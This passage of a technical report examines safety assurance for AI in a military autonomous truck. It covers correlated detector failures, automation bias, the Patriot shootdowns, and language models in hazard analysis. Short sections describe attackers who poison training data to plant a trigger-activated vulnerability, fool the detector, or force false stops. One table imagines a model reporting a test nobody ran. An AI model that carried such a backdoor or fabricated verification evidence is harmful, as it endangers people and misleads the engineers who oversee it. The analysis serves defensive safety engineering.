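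This is a common-cause failure, in which two or more safeguards fail for the same reason. It can happen even if two detectors share no code or training images, because smoke makes the task harder for both. The detector in the earlier example missed 1 percent of people in tested conditions and 30 percent in untested conditions, such as smoke, which made up 5 percent of encounters. Suppose a second detector has the same miss rates, and the two fail independently within each kind of condition. Multiplying their overall miss rates of 2.45 percent suggests that both will miss about 6 people in 10,000. They will actually both miss about 46, including 45 in the untested conditions.

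Two detectors also produce more false stops, because either can trigger the brake. Requiring both to agree would reduce false stops, but the truck would no longer brake for people that only the second detector sees. If each detector misses 1 percent of people and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, the truck would fail to brake for 169 people in 10,000, compared with 100 for a single detector.

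### Evidence that failures coincide

Butler and Finelli's argument about voting programs relied on an experiment with conventional software. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities separately write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests.

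In a million further tests, six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded more than 99 percent of the time. Yet on some inputs, eight programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, the chance of any such case in the million tests would have been less than one in 5,000, even if every program had failed on 1 percent of inputs. Knight and Leveson, as quoted on Ganssle's engineering blog, rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99 percent confidence level.

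The students reported surprisingly similar views on which parts of the problem were hardest. This suggests that programmers can independently make the same mistakes because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

Most of the students in the Knight and Leveson experiment had only a few months' work experience, and professional teams might do better. Some advocates of N-version programming also criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. But *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a later, partial replication by Hatton also found that the versions did not fail independently. Hatton later showed that several versions could still be more reliable than one. Extra versions often do help, and the usual mistake is to overstate how much.

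Recent studies have found that language models also tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so buying the two best models may not provide much diversity.

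The 60 percent figure measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so it can't go into the formula for two detectors. It is more relevant to a design that treats agreement as a sign of correctness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that one such design, a majority vote of 15 models, answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote often chose a wrong answer that most of them shared.

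One correct detector among several is more useful for braking a truck than one correct answer among several is in a quiz, because the truck can stop whenever any detector reports a person. However, the truck will then also stop whenever any detector gives a false alarm.

Forecasting gives a more direct measure of correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These correlations concern the size of forecasting errors, so they are not estimates for pedestrian detectors, but they make zero correlation a poor default assumption for two learned systems.

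### Making the failures less alike

Using different sensors, training data or methods can remove some common causes, but each leaves others in place.

- **Different sensors.** A thermal camera can detect a warm person in the dark, when an ordinary camera may not. Neither can detect someone behind a wall, and mud may cover both if they sit side by side on the bumper.
- **Different training data.** A second team may photograph people whom the first team left out. Both teams may still leave out the same rare events, such as another vehicle throwing a pedestrian into the truck's path.
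- **Different methods.** A laser rangefinder has no training data, so it can't share the detector's blind spot for white camouflage. But thick smoke may affect both, and the rangefinder will also stop the truck for bushes.

Using a different method is probably the most valuable of these for the truck, because the rangefinder measures distance and doesn't have to recognize a person. The two safeguards may still share a computer, a power supply and the brakes. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration disabled all three parts of a triply redundant system.

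As with the voting programs, only a large test can show how much diversity has helped. The test should include plenty of smoke, snow and darkness, since most joint misses are likely to happen in those conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but they call it naive to multiply the failure rates to estimate how often the systems fail together.

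### Conventional guards or learned ones

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to trust AI as little as possible and to rely on a conventional guard for the final protection. Their main reason is that engineers can understand a conventional guard almost completely, which also makes its test results more informative. If engineers know nothing else about a system, 1,000 hours of testing without a failure gives about an even chance of another 1,000 hours without one. If analysis of the design has already made them 95 percent confident that the guard has no dangerous faults, the same test makes another 10,000 hours without a failure likely. The test may not support this tenfold longer prediction for a learned guard, because nobody can inspect its design in the same way.

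The case for learned guards is that conventional ones are crude. A rangefinder stops the truck only once something is in front of it. A learned monitor might recognize a soldier walking toward the road and slow the truck a few seconds earlier, which could prevent an accident when braking at the last second would be too late. It might also ignore a bush that would make the rangefinder stop the truck.

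Bloomfield and Rushby take this objection seriously and suggest using both. Nuclear plants already have layers of this kind. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes if conditions begin to drift, and a shutdown system provides the final protection. The limitation system makes emergency shutdowns rarer, but the plant's safety does not depend on it. In a vehicle, a learned guard could serve as the limitation system and a conventional brake as the shutdown system.

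This changes how much the program has to prove about the learned guard. Suppose a truck's rangefinder would trigger ten emergency stops in 100 hours, and a learned guard that slows the truck or steers around obstacles reduces this to two. If the learned guard performs much worse than expected, the truck goes back to ten emergency stops. In a depot, the extra stops are a nuisance, but the rangefinder still protects people, so modest evidence for the learned guard is enough. In a convoy, the stops themselves can kill, so the learned guard's performance affects safety and needs stronger evidence.

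For the truck, the layered design is more convincing than a second neural network with an assumed failure rate. It works best where a conventional guard can cover the dangerous cases without stopping the truck too often, as in a depot where nothing should be in the lane. It leaves open what to do when the truck is driving at speed on a bush-lined road. If the rangefinder is too disruptive there and the program turns it off, the learned detector becomes the last protection.

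Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest having several conventional guards, each for a narrow set of conditions, with an assured selector that activates the right one. The truck could use its rangefinder and bumper switch in the depot, and a strict speed limit on the road. A satellite navigation receiver could make that choice because the depot has a fixed boundary.

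## How operators and adversaries change what an AI mitigation achieves

A range test measures how often a detector recognizes people. In service, a remote operator may stop paying attention to its alarms, and an enemy may try to fool its camera. Either can prevent a detector that tested well from protecting people, even if the detector itself has not changed.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the truck's detector doesn't brake but sounds an alarm for a remote operator. As in the earlier example, someone enters the truck's path once every 100 hours. Divide those 100 hours into 10,000 intervals of 36 seconds, so that one interval contains a hazard and 9,999 don't. The detector catches 99 percent of hazards and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the empty intervals. On average, the operator hears:

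- real alarms: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
- false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 = 99.99

The fraction of alarms that are real is 0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99), or about 1 in 100. The operator hears one alarm an hour, and a real one comes about once in four days of nonstop driving. The detector matches the accuracy in its test report, but empty intervals are so common that even a small error rate on them produces most of the alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 intervals to about 1 in 10,000.

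People who hear mostly false alarms start to ignore them, which is called alarm fatigue. Kroll and Berzins describe a 2009 collision on the Washington, DC, metro, in which a train hit a stopped one, killing nine people and injuring more than 80. An alarm had alerted dispatchers to a faulty track circuit there, which meant the system would not detect a stopped train. But the dispatchers received about 8,000 such alarms a week and didn't treat this one as unusual.

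The safety credit for a warning therefore has to include the operator's response. If the truck's operator reacts in time to only half of the alarms, a detector that catches 99 percent of hazards prevents 49.5 percent of the accidents. Engineers could make the detector less sensitive, so that it catches 95 percent of hazards and gives a false alarm in one of every 2,000 intervals without a hazard. One alarm in six would then be real. If the operator reacted in time to 90 percent of the alarms, the detector would prevent 85.5 percent of the accidents, even though it misses more hazards. These response rates are invented, but a program could measure real ones by staging hazards during ordinary shifts.

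### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because no alert came. Complacency is the loss of attention that comes from supervising a system that nearly always works. Kroll and Berzins give the example of a guard who comes to expect an empty screen after watching camera feeds for a long time.

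Complacency can remove a safeguard that the analysis still counts. Suppose an operator watching the truck's video would notice 80 percent of people unaided, and the detector misses 2.45 percent. If the operator keeps watching as carefully as before and the two miss people independently, together they miss about 0.5 percent. If the operator stops watching and waits for the alarm, the miss rate rises to 2.45 percent, about five times as high.

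Better automation can make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has never seen the detector miss anyone has little reason to keep looking for people it might have missed.

The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, in which people reject automated advice that is better than their own judgment. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, a warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

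### Experiments with wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; journal publication 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the shape of an airplane's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they completed ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and with these features partly or fully hidden. In most of these rounds, they gave an answer, received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

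Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds that allowed it. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge of AI, 25 percent for those with moderate knowledge and 16 percent for those with the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make operators rely on it more. However, these percentages measure reliance rather than error, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right.

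Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those with correct advice, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

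The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure is hard to interpret. It is supposed to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet the cadets' 516 trials are close to the number of easier rounds in which they would have received AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). If the count includes trials in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer, then in many of the "rejections" participants were sensibly keeping that answer.

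Military training may explain why the cadets did better, but the experiment can't establish this because the civilians answered in 2022, before AI became so familiar. The cadets were also students taking a survey for a small course bonus, with nobody in danger. The design couldn't measure errors of omission, the kind that a silent detector would cause. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the source had been extensively tested, but whether the source was AI or human made little difference. Operators like these might therefore use a detector more sensibly if they knew its test record.

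### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Patriot air and missile defense system protected coalition forces from ballistic missiles but also shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three crew members. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* identifies the aircraft as an American and a British fighter. Patriot's software was conventional, so the incidents are not evidence about machine learning, but a safeguard that uses machine learning could put its operators in the same position as Patriot's.

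The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, judged the Patriot missile defense a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. But the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 percent of engagements and called that rate unacceptable. That figure is consistent with two friendly aircraft out of 11 engagements, with the nine missiles making up the rest.

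Patriot faced a severe base-rate problem because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. It shot down only one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties, yet almost one in five of its engagements was against a friendly aircraft. A test with 100 missiles and 100 friendly aircraft would probably not have revealed this error. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, enough for even a very unlikely failure to happen.

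The board found three main shortfalls. First, the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Second, Patriot batteries had weak links to other air defenses, so a crew often couldn't check a target against anyone else's information. Third, Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach made sense during a heavy missile attack, but not when many friendly aircraft were flying nearby.

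Training had also weakened the skills that crews needed to question the software. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. It quotes an Army briefing on how some of the skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them "have atrophied." The Register (2004) quotes a CBS report that Patriot screens sometimes showed missiles that didn't exist and labeled friendly aircraft as incoming missiles, so operators were unsure which targets were real.

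False identification also endangered the Patriot crews. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. Fox News reported that the battery had mistakenly tracked the aircraft.

### Taking more risk when protected

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard makes the activity feel safer. In the earlier example, the detector reduced the number of people struck in a million hours from 1,000 to 24.5. If soldiers who trust the brake step in front of trucks five times as often, the number rises to about 122. The detector is still worth having, since people would have to step out 41 times as often to cancel its benefit. But a detector that catches only half of the people who step out would lose its whole benefit if people did so twice as often.

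The new habit is most dangerous around trucks without a detector. Suppose one truck in ten has no detector, but soldiers step out in front of every truck five times as often as before. The trucks without detectors then strike 500 people and the others about 110, so a tenth of the fleet causes 82 percent of the accidents. If the soldiers' behavior had not changed, the whole fleet would have struck about 122 people.

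These increases are hypothetical, and testing the detector would not reveal the real increase. A program could estimate it by counting how often people step in front of trucks before and after installing the detector. Marking trucks whose detector is missing or switched off might also help, but only if soldiers notice the mark.

### Training, displays and practice without the aid

After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. But human control takes time, and crews might still need the automatic mode in a heavy missile attack, so they have to know which mode is on.

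Confusion about modes can cause accidents. Kroll and Berzins describe how the crew of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* tried to slow the ship near a tanker without realizing that the throttles for its two propellers weren't linked. They accidentally turned the ship and couldn't recover in time, partly because they were unsure which console had control. Ten sailors died in the collision. The truck's convoy mode could cause similar confusion when the truck returns to a depot.

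Kroll and Berzins expect training and experience to reduce mode confusion but not complacency, which develops through experience as operators watch the system work day after day. Automation also gives operators less practice at the task they must take over when it fails. Regular sessions without the detector, on a closed course with dummies, could maintain that skill. They would also show how many people an operator notices unaided, which safety analysts need to know before they count the operator as a backup.

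Displays help most when they make the advice easy to check. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the best protection against automation bias is to encourage people to verify the output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. An alarm that reads "person, 94 percent" gives the operator nothing to verify, whereas a close-up of what triggered it would let the operator quickly recognize a scarecrow. Even a display like this doesn't help if the truck has to brake within a second, because the operator has no time to check it.

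### An opponent who chooses the conditions

An enemy can also cause the detector's errors on purpose. An "adversarial example" is an input that closely resembles one a model handles correctly but makes it give a different answer. In 2022 Kroll and Berzins reported that researchers had defeated every known defense against such inputs, and that a recent advance had helped but not solved the problem. They also cited work suggesting that this weakness is inherent in how deep learning achieves its accuracy.

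Image models can be fragile even when nobody is attacking them. Kroll and Berzins describe a study in which researchers rebuilt standard image benchmarks with new pictures, and leading models performed poorly on the new versions. An opponent may not need a sophisticated alteration if ordinary but unfamiliar conditions, such as smoke, are enough to make a model fail.

Suppose an opponent can control a share *q* of the encounters and make the detector miss a share *a* of the people in them. The overall miss rate is then

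(1 − q) × 0.0245 + q × a

| What the opponent can do | Miss rate | People struck in a million hours | Reduction in accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.45% | 24.5 | 41-fold |
| Defeat the detector in a tenth of encounters | 12.2% | 122 | 8-fold |
| Create smoke in every encounter | 30% | 300 | 3-fold |
| Defeat the detector in every encounter | 100% | 1,000 | None |

A longer random test does little to show which row applies. Suppose one appearance in 100,000 always defeats the detector. A test of 2,995 random encounters has only a 3 percent chance of including that appearance, which hardly affects the accident rate in peacetime. But an opponent who discovers it can use it every time, against every truck with the same model. The miss rate then depends on the opponent's skill and effort, which have no stable frequency that engineers can measure on a test range.

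A program can instead ask a skilled team to try to defeat the detector, and record how much time and access the team needed. Access matters because, as Kroll and Berzins explain, an adversary who can query a model may learn enough to construct inputs that fool it. A failed attempt is useful evidence, but the program can't convert it into a probability for the risk matrix because the next team may be better.

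### Stopping the truck on purpose

An opponent might also exploit a weakness that trucks without a detector don't have, by making the detector report a person who isn't there. The truck would then brake as its designers intended, and the opponent would have disabled it without damaging it.

In the earlier convoy example, false stops happened at random moments and one in 100 caused a serious accident. About one false stop every ten hours was enough to cancel the detector's benefit. An opponent would trigger false stops when the convoy was already in danger. If half of these deliberate stops led to an equally serious accident, about one every 500 hours would cancel the benefit.

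If a truck brakes for people who aren't there, a commander might switch off its person detector, which would leave real people on foot unprotected. An independent rangefinder could help by showing that the road is empty. But if the rangefinder could cancel the braking, an opponent who fooled it could keep the truck from braking for a real person.

### Corrupted data and false signals

Some attacks take place before the truck leaves the factory. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) warns that an attacker who can alter training data or the training process could plant a vulnerability that stays inactive until a trigger appears. As with the blind spot in snow, longer testing won't reveal the vulnerability if the tests never include the trigger.

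Kroll and Berzins note that data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's data, is harder to detect than a leak, because a leak may become visible when the stolen data come out. The extent of past poisoning is largely unknown. Researchers have developed ways to measure how much an attacker could change a model this way, but the results depend on assumptions that a program would have to justify. A more direct precaution is to protect the data against tampering from the moment of collection. Good tools for this exist, though organizations use them less than tools for keeping data secret.

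False sensor signals can defeat safeguards that contain no AI. One design described earlier uses a satellite navigation receiver to activate the rangefinder in the depot and a speed limit on the road. If an opponent gave the receiver a false position, the truck could turn off a working rangefinder in a crowded depot. A safer design would keep the rangefinder on until a second source, such as a switch at the depot gate, confirmed that the truck had left.

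### Between the safety and cybersecurity reviews

The July 2025 guide applies to every AI system the department operates, including weapons and autonomous vehicles. Before a program can use a system, an official must authorize it based on its cybersecurity risk. The model doesn't need its own authorization, but the team assesses it and adds the results to the file for the computers that run it. The guide sets no performance expectations for AI systems and states that authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", although they should consider performance figures in their decisions.

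The guide lists evasion and poisoning as threats. For systems in use, its main protections are configuration control, identity checks, encryption, contingency plans, scanning and monitoring. These make it harder to replace the model or tamper with its files. They protect much less against altered clothing, because the image reaches the model through the camera like any other. The guide also recommends checking inputs, but a valid image can still produce a wrong answer.

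MIL-STD-882E defines a mishap as an unintended event, so a safety team might decide that a collision an enemy caused on purpose is a security matter. The cybersecurity guide does not mention MIL-STD-882E. The table shows how two competent teams could each finish their work and still leave something out. Its entries are interpretations, not rules from either document.

| Event | Safety review | Cybersecurity review |
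|---|---|---|
| An intruder replaces the model | May assume that the truck has the tested version | Covers it |
| Smoke hides a person by chance | Covers it | Leaves it to performance testing |
| An enemy alters clothing to defeat the detector | May exclude it as deliberate | May treat it as a performance problem |
| An enemy triggers false stops | May count only accidental ones | May find no breach of the computer |
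| A security update slows the detector | May not know about the update | Retests the model, but perhaps not the truck's stopping distance |

The last of these can matter even when no enemy is present, because any delay lengthens the stopping distance.

The guide partly addresses this. It calls for testing AI in a realistic "contested" environment, where someone plays the enemy, and for adding the model's test results to the authorization file. But it is tailoring guidance, and each organization decides how much risk it will tolerate. Kroll and Berzins also doubt that cybersecurity frameworks like the one behind the guide reduce hazards at all. They write that these frameworks, unlike those for system safety, "are not known to improve outcomes."

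In September 2025, two months after the guide appeared, the department, under its new name, the Department of War (2025), announced a five-phase approach to cybersecurity risk with continuous monitoring and active defense. Monitoring could reveal a sudden rise in false stops if someone collects braking records as well as network data. A program could also add deliberately caused misses and false stops to its hazard log, as causes of hazards already listed there, and have both teams plan a test in which people try to fool the truck.

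## Using language models to find hazards and propose mitigations

A safety team can plan for hazards such as altered clothing or deliberate false stops only if someone thinks of them. Large language models can suggest such hazards in minutes. ISO/IEC TR 5469 has separate usage levels for AI that only helps with development, as it does here. The main danger in this use is that a hazard is never recorded in the hazard log.

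### A short STPA example

Much of the research uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method the Army's aviation safety office applied to its planned aircraft. Suppose the truck has braked automatically, and a remote operator can hold down a button to drive it slowly forward. The analysis has four steps:

1. **List losses and hazards.** The loss is someone's death or injury. The hazard is a state of the whole system that could lead to it, such as the truck moving while a person is underneath.
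2. **Draw the control structure.** The operator is a controller, holding the button is a control action, and the truck's video is the feedback.
3. **Find unsafe control actions.** The operator might not press the button when the truck has to leave an ambush, might press it while someone is underneath, might press it before a person has walked clear, or might hold it too long.
4. **Find loss scenarios.** The operator might press the button with someone underneath because the camera faces forward and the last hundred stops were false alarms.

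According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), analysts at the third step of STPA don't yet ask why an action would happen or whether a mitigation already prevents it. This keeps them from dismissing a dangerous action too early.

The fourth step is to suggest mitigations, such as a sensor under the truck that disables the button. The team then repeats the analysis with the sensor included, because a false reading could trap the truck in an ambush.

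### What the model drafts and what people check

A language model can draft every step. The checks in this table are suggestions for the truck.

| Step | What analysts ask the model for | What a person checks |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | Who could be harmed, how, and in what conditions | Whether each hazard is a state of the whole truck, and who is missing |
| Control structure | Controllers, commands and feedback | Whether it matches the drawings and what operators really do |
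| Unsafe control actions | Ways each command could be dangerous | Whether each one could lead to a listed hazard |
| Loss scenarios | Causes and possible mitigations | Whether the cause is physically possible and a stronger mitigation exists |

The first check matters because a model can confuse a hazard with a component failure. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a set of slides, reports that ChatGPT could not produce a satellite hazard that met the STPA handbook's definition. For example, it proposed that the onboard processor "fails to execute command and control operations correctly", which is a component failure.

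Hong and colleagues demonstrated the process on an app that recommends hiking trails. With help from the model GPT-4o, they listed 20 groups that the app could affect, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Analyzing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. They then used the model to merge the hazards into 50, while a person supervised how broad each one became.

Merging similar hazards makes the list manageable, but it can hide a hazard. If "the truck moves while someone is underneath" becomes part of "the truck hits a person", the team may never think to put a sensor under the truck.

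*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha et al., 2026) describes a tool that keeps a language model from skipping any type of unsafe control action. For every command in the control structure, ordinary software creates four slots, one for each type, and the model has to fill each slot or explain why that type doesn't apply. Other checks flag vague requirements and compare any standards the model cites with a reference list.

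However, the model writes the control structure itself, and any command it leaves out gets no slots. If it omits the mechanic's command to switch off the detector for maintenance, nobody will consider whether the mechanic might forget to switch it back on. A person should therefore check the control structure especially carefully before the model continues.

### The first experiments

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT 78 questions about three versions of a water heater. Each question named a command and a way it could go wrong. For example, they asked whether opening the inflow valve too early could push the outgoing water above 90 degrees Celsius. They were both experienced with STPA, and they marked every word of the answers as useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

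The researchers found something useful in 64 percent of ChatGPT's answers and something incorrect in 59 percent. The share of incorrect words rose from 11 percent for the simplest heater to 36 percent for the most complex, which was still much simpler than a truck. But checking ChatGPT's reasoning often gave the researchers new ideas, even when the reasoning was wrong.

In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's analyses of an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand with published human analyses. When they gave ChatGPT only the names of the system and the method, it found some new unsafe control actions but missed some on the published lists. When they led it through the steps one at a time, it found everything on those lists and more. The best results came when experts analyzed each answer before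 asking the next question, although some of that improvement may have come from the experts' own knowledge.

A prompt that makes a list of unsafe control actions look more accurate can also make it less complete. A prompt built around STPA's categories raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points compared with a plain question, but it produced 1.5 fewer correct unsafe control actions per command than a general-purpose prompt.

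### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Later studies also found problems when models worked alone. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) report in *Large language models powered system safety assessment* that ChatGPT and Gemini did not use systems thinking or follow up on their own earlier answers. This is a serious weakness in a method where each step builds on the last.

*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) tested language models on HAZOP, a method common in chemical plants that examines deviations such as "no flow" or "too hot". Only 19 to 37 percent of the models' scenarios were semantically valid. The safeguards the models proposed were mostly procedures, which belong to the weakest group in MIL-STD-882E's order of precedence. A model with this bias might suggest training soldiers to keep clear of the truck without suggesting a bumper switch.

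Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on an emergency brake, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The models listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system on average. Without an expert analysis for comparison, it is unclear whether the longest lists covered more dangers or only divided the same ones more finely. One model gave incomplete answers for eight slots, which the tool recorded as "not applicable". The tool logs such failures, but a hurried reviewer could take a "not applicable" entry to mean that no danger exists.

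The largest test is in *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used 3,000 cases from real car projects. Each case describes a driving situation in which the car produces unintended drive force. Certified engineers had described the danger and rated how often the situation occurs, how severe the harm could be and whether people could avoid it. Under ISO 26262, these ratings determine either an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, D being the strictest, or "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough.

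Nine models, including GPT-5.5, attempted 1,000 of these cases after receiving three solved examples for each. Another model scored their descriptions from 0 to 1 by comparing them with the engineers' versions. All nine scored above 0.95 for identifying the people at risk, but none scored above 0.2 for the chain of events leading to the danger. Wu and colleagues describe hazard generation as the models' stronger task, but the high scores for people at risk account for much of that result.

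The models were also poor at assigning safety levels. The best model scored 0.261 out of a possible 1 on a measure that gives every level equal weight. On average, the models rated 14.9 percent of the cases at levels A to C as QM, which would remove their special safety requirements.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised this error rate to 41.0 percent. Yet at least six of the nine models also assigned the correct level more often, probably because many of the cases really are QM, so a model that chooses QM more often gets more of them right. Like the shell inspector that passes every shell, a model can become more accurate overall while missing more of the dangerous cases.

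### Hazards missing from every list

Recall is the share of real hazards that an analysis finds. If a model finds 45 of the 50 hazards on an expert list for a truck, its recall appears to be 90 percent. But if the truck has 80 hazards and none of the model's other suggestions are real hazards, its recall is only 56 percent.

Nobody can confirm that a list of hazards is complete before the system is in use. Siddique (2026) points out in *The Competence Shadow* that new kinds of failure are often discovered only through accidents, sometimes years later, and that companies rarely share their incident records. The experiments could therefore measure only some kinds of omission, or none.

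| Study | What researchers compared the model with | Missed hazards measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Diemert and Weber | Their own judgment of each answer | No, because people chose every question |
| Qi and colleagues | Published human analyses | Only those on the published lists |
| Hong and colleagues | Nothing | No |
| Tetteh and colleagues | A keyword search for general themes | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Engineers' work on each case | Only omissions within a given case, because every case had the same malfunction |

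A program could give a model the design of a machine that later had an accident and check whether the model lists the cause. The accident would have to be more recent than the model's training data, or the model might repeat the accident report. The test would cover only hazards that have already caused accidents.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), an STPA study, used a language model to draft loss scenarios. It warns that using a model this way can skew which scenarios people consider and doesn't guarantee full coverage, and it treats the results as candidates rather than a complete list.

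### Three ways to divide the work

Usually, the model writes a draft and people review it. This is fast, but a fluent draft can anchor the reviewers, so that they don't look far beyond its categories. Siddique describes several ways this form of automation bias could happen. Reviewers may spend most of their time checking what the model found, and they may doubt a hazard that only they noticed. Managers may also shorten the schedule because the draft took minutes.

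Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The result shows that people can do worse with AI than without it, though the consultants weren't analyzing hazards.

In the second procedure, people finish their own analysis and then ask the model what they missed. In the third, people and the model work separately, and a lead analyst merges the results. Siddique compares the three procedures by assuming that a person working alone finds 85 percent of hazards and a model finds 65 percent.

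For a person reviewing the model's draft, Siddique assumes that three effects of the draft multiply the person's ability to find other hazards by 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, leaving about 17 percent of it. A shorter schedule then removes 40 percent of what is left. Together, the model and the person find

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.68

or 68 percent of the hazards, fewer than the person would find alone. Siddique calculates 90 percent when people work first and 88 percent when both work separately.

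These figures are calculated, not measured, and the ranking depends heavily on the assumptions. The 88 percent figure is for three people, while the other two procedures use one. With one person, the same formula gives 84 percent, which is less than that person would find alone. That can't be right, because merging a second list with the first doesn't remove hazards from it. The 90 percent figure assumes that people have as much time as before. If managers also cut that time by 40 percent, and the person finds 40 percent fewer hazards as a result, the figure falls to 67 percent.

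Qi and colleagues' results are a reason not to dismiss the first procedure. ChatGPT drafted each step, and the experts who questioned it ended up with a longer list of unsafe control actions than the published analyses. But the study had no comparison group of experts who spent the same time working without ChatGPT, so the results don't show which procedure is best.

For the truck, having people write their list before consulting the model still seems the best default, if they keep enough time to do it properly. The model then can't anchor them as they write, and its suggestions can only add to their list. But it may copy how they divided up the problem and so have the same gaps.

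Having people and the model search separately takes more work, but it gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Suppose people find 40 hazards, the model finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The model found 24 of the people's 40, or 60 percent. If its 30 hazards are also 60 percent of all hazards, the total is 50. The merged list has 46, so about four are missing.

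This estimate is probably too low, because a hazard that is hard for people to think of may also be hard for a model that learned from people's writing. If both the people and the model miss another ten hazards, the overlap stays the same, so the estimate is still four when 14 are missing. Adding a second model may not help much, since different models often make the same errors.

### Deciding how much to trust the tool

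Tool qualification means showing that engineers can rely on a tool for a particular job. How much confidence they need depends on whether an error in the tool's output could make the system unsafe, and whether later work would catch the error. Siddique notes that ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 address qualification, and that a draft of ISO/IEC TS 22440 has an annex on AI tools.

The same language model could need very different levels of confidence for different jobs on the truck.

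| What the model writes | Possible error | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard log | Leaves out a person under the truck | Perhaps nothing before an accident |
| Test case | Expects the wrong stopping distance, so a good truck fails | Engineers who investigate the failure |
| Test case | Sets too easy a limit, so a bad truck passes | A separate check against the requirements |
| Verification evidence | Reports that the truck passed a test nobody ran | A comparison with the original test records |

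The error rate alone is a poor guide because later checks catch some kinds of error more often than others. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 test cases wrong and later checks catch 45 of those errors, leaving five. If the model also leaves 20 hazards out of a log and no later check would reveal them, all 20 omissions remain.

A check that is independent of the tool can reduce how much confidence a program needs in the tool itself. For verification evidence, ordinary software could reject any claim that doesn't match a signed test record. No similar check can find every hazard missing from a hazard log, so people need to do more of that search themselves.

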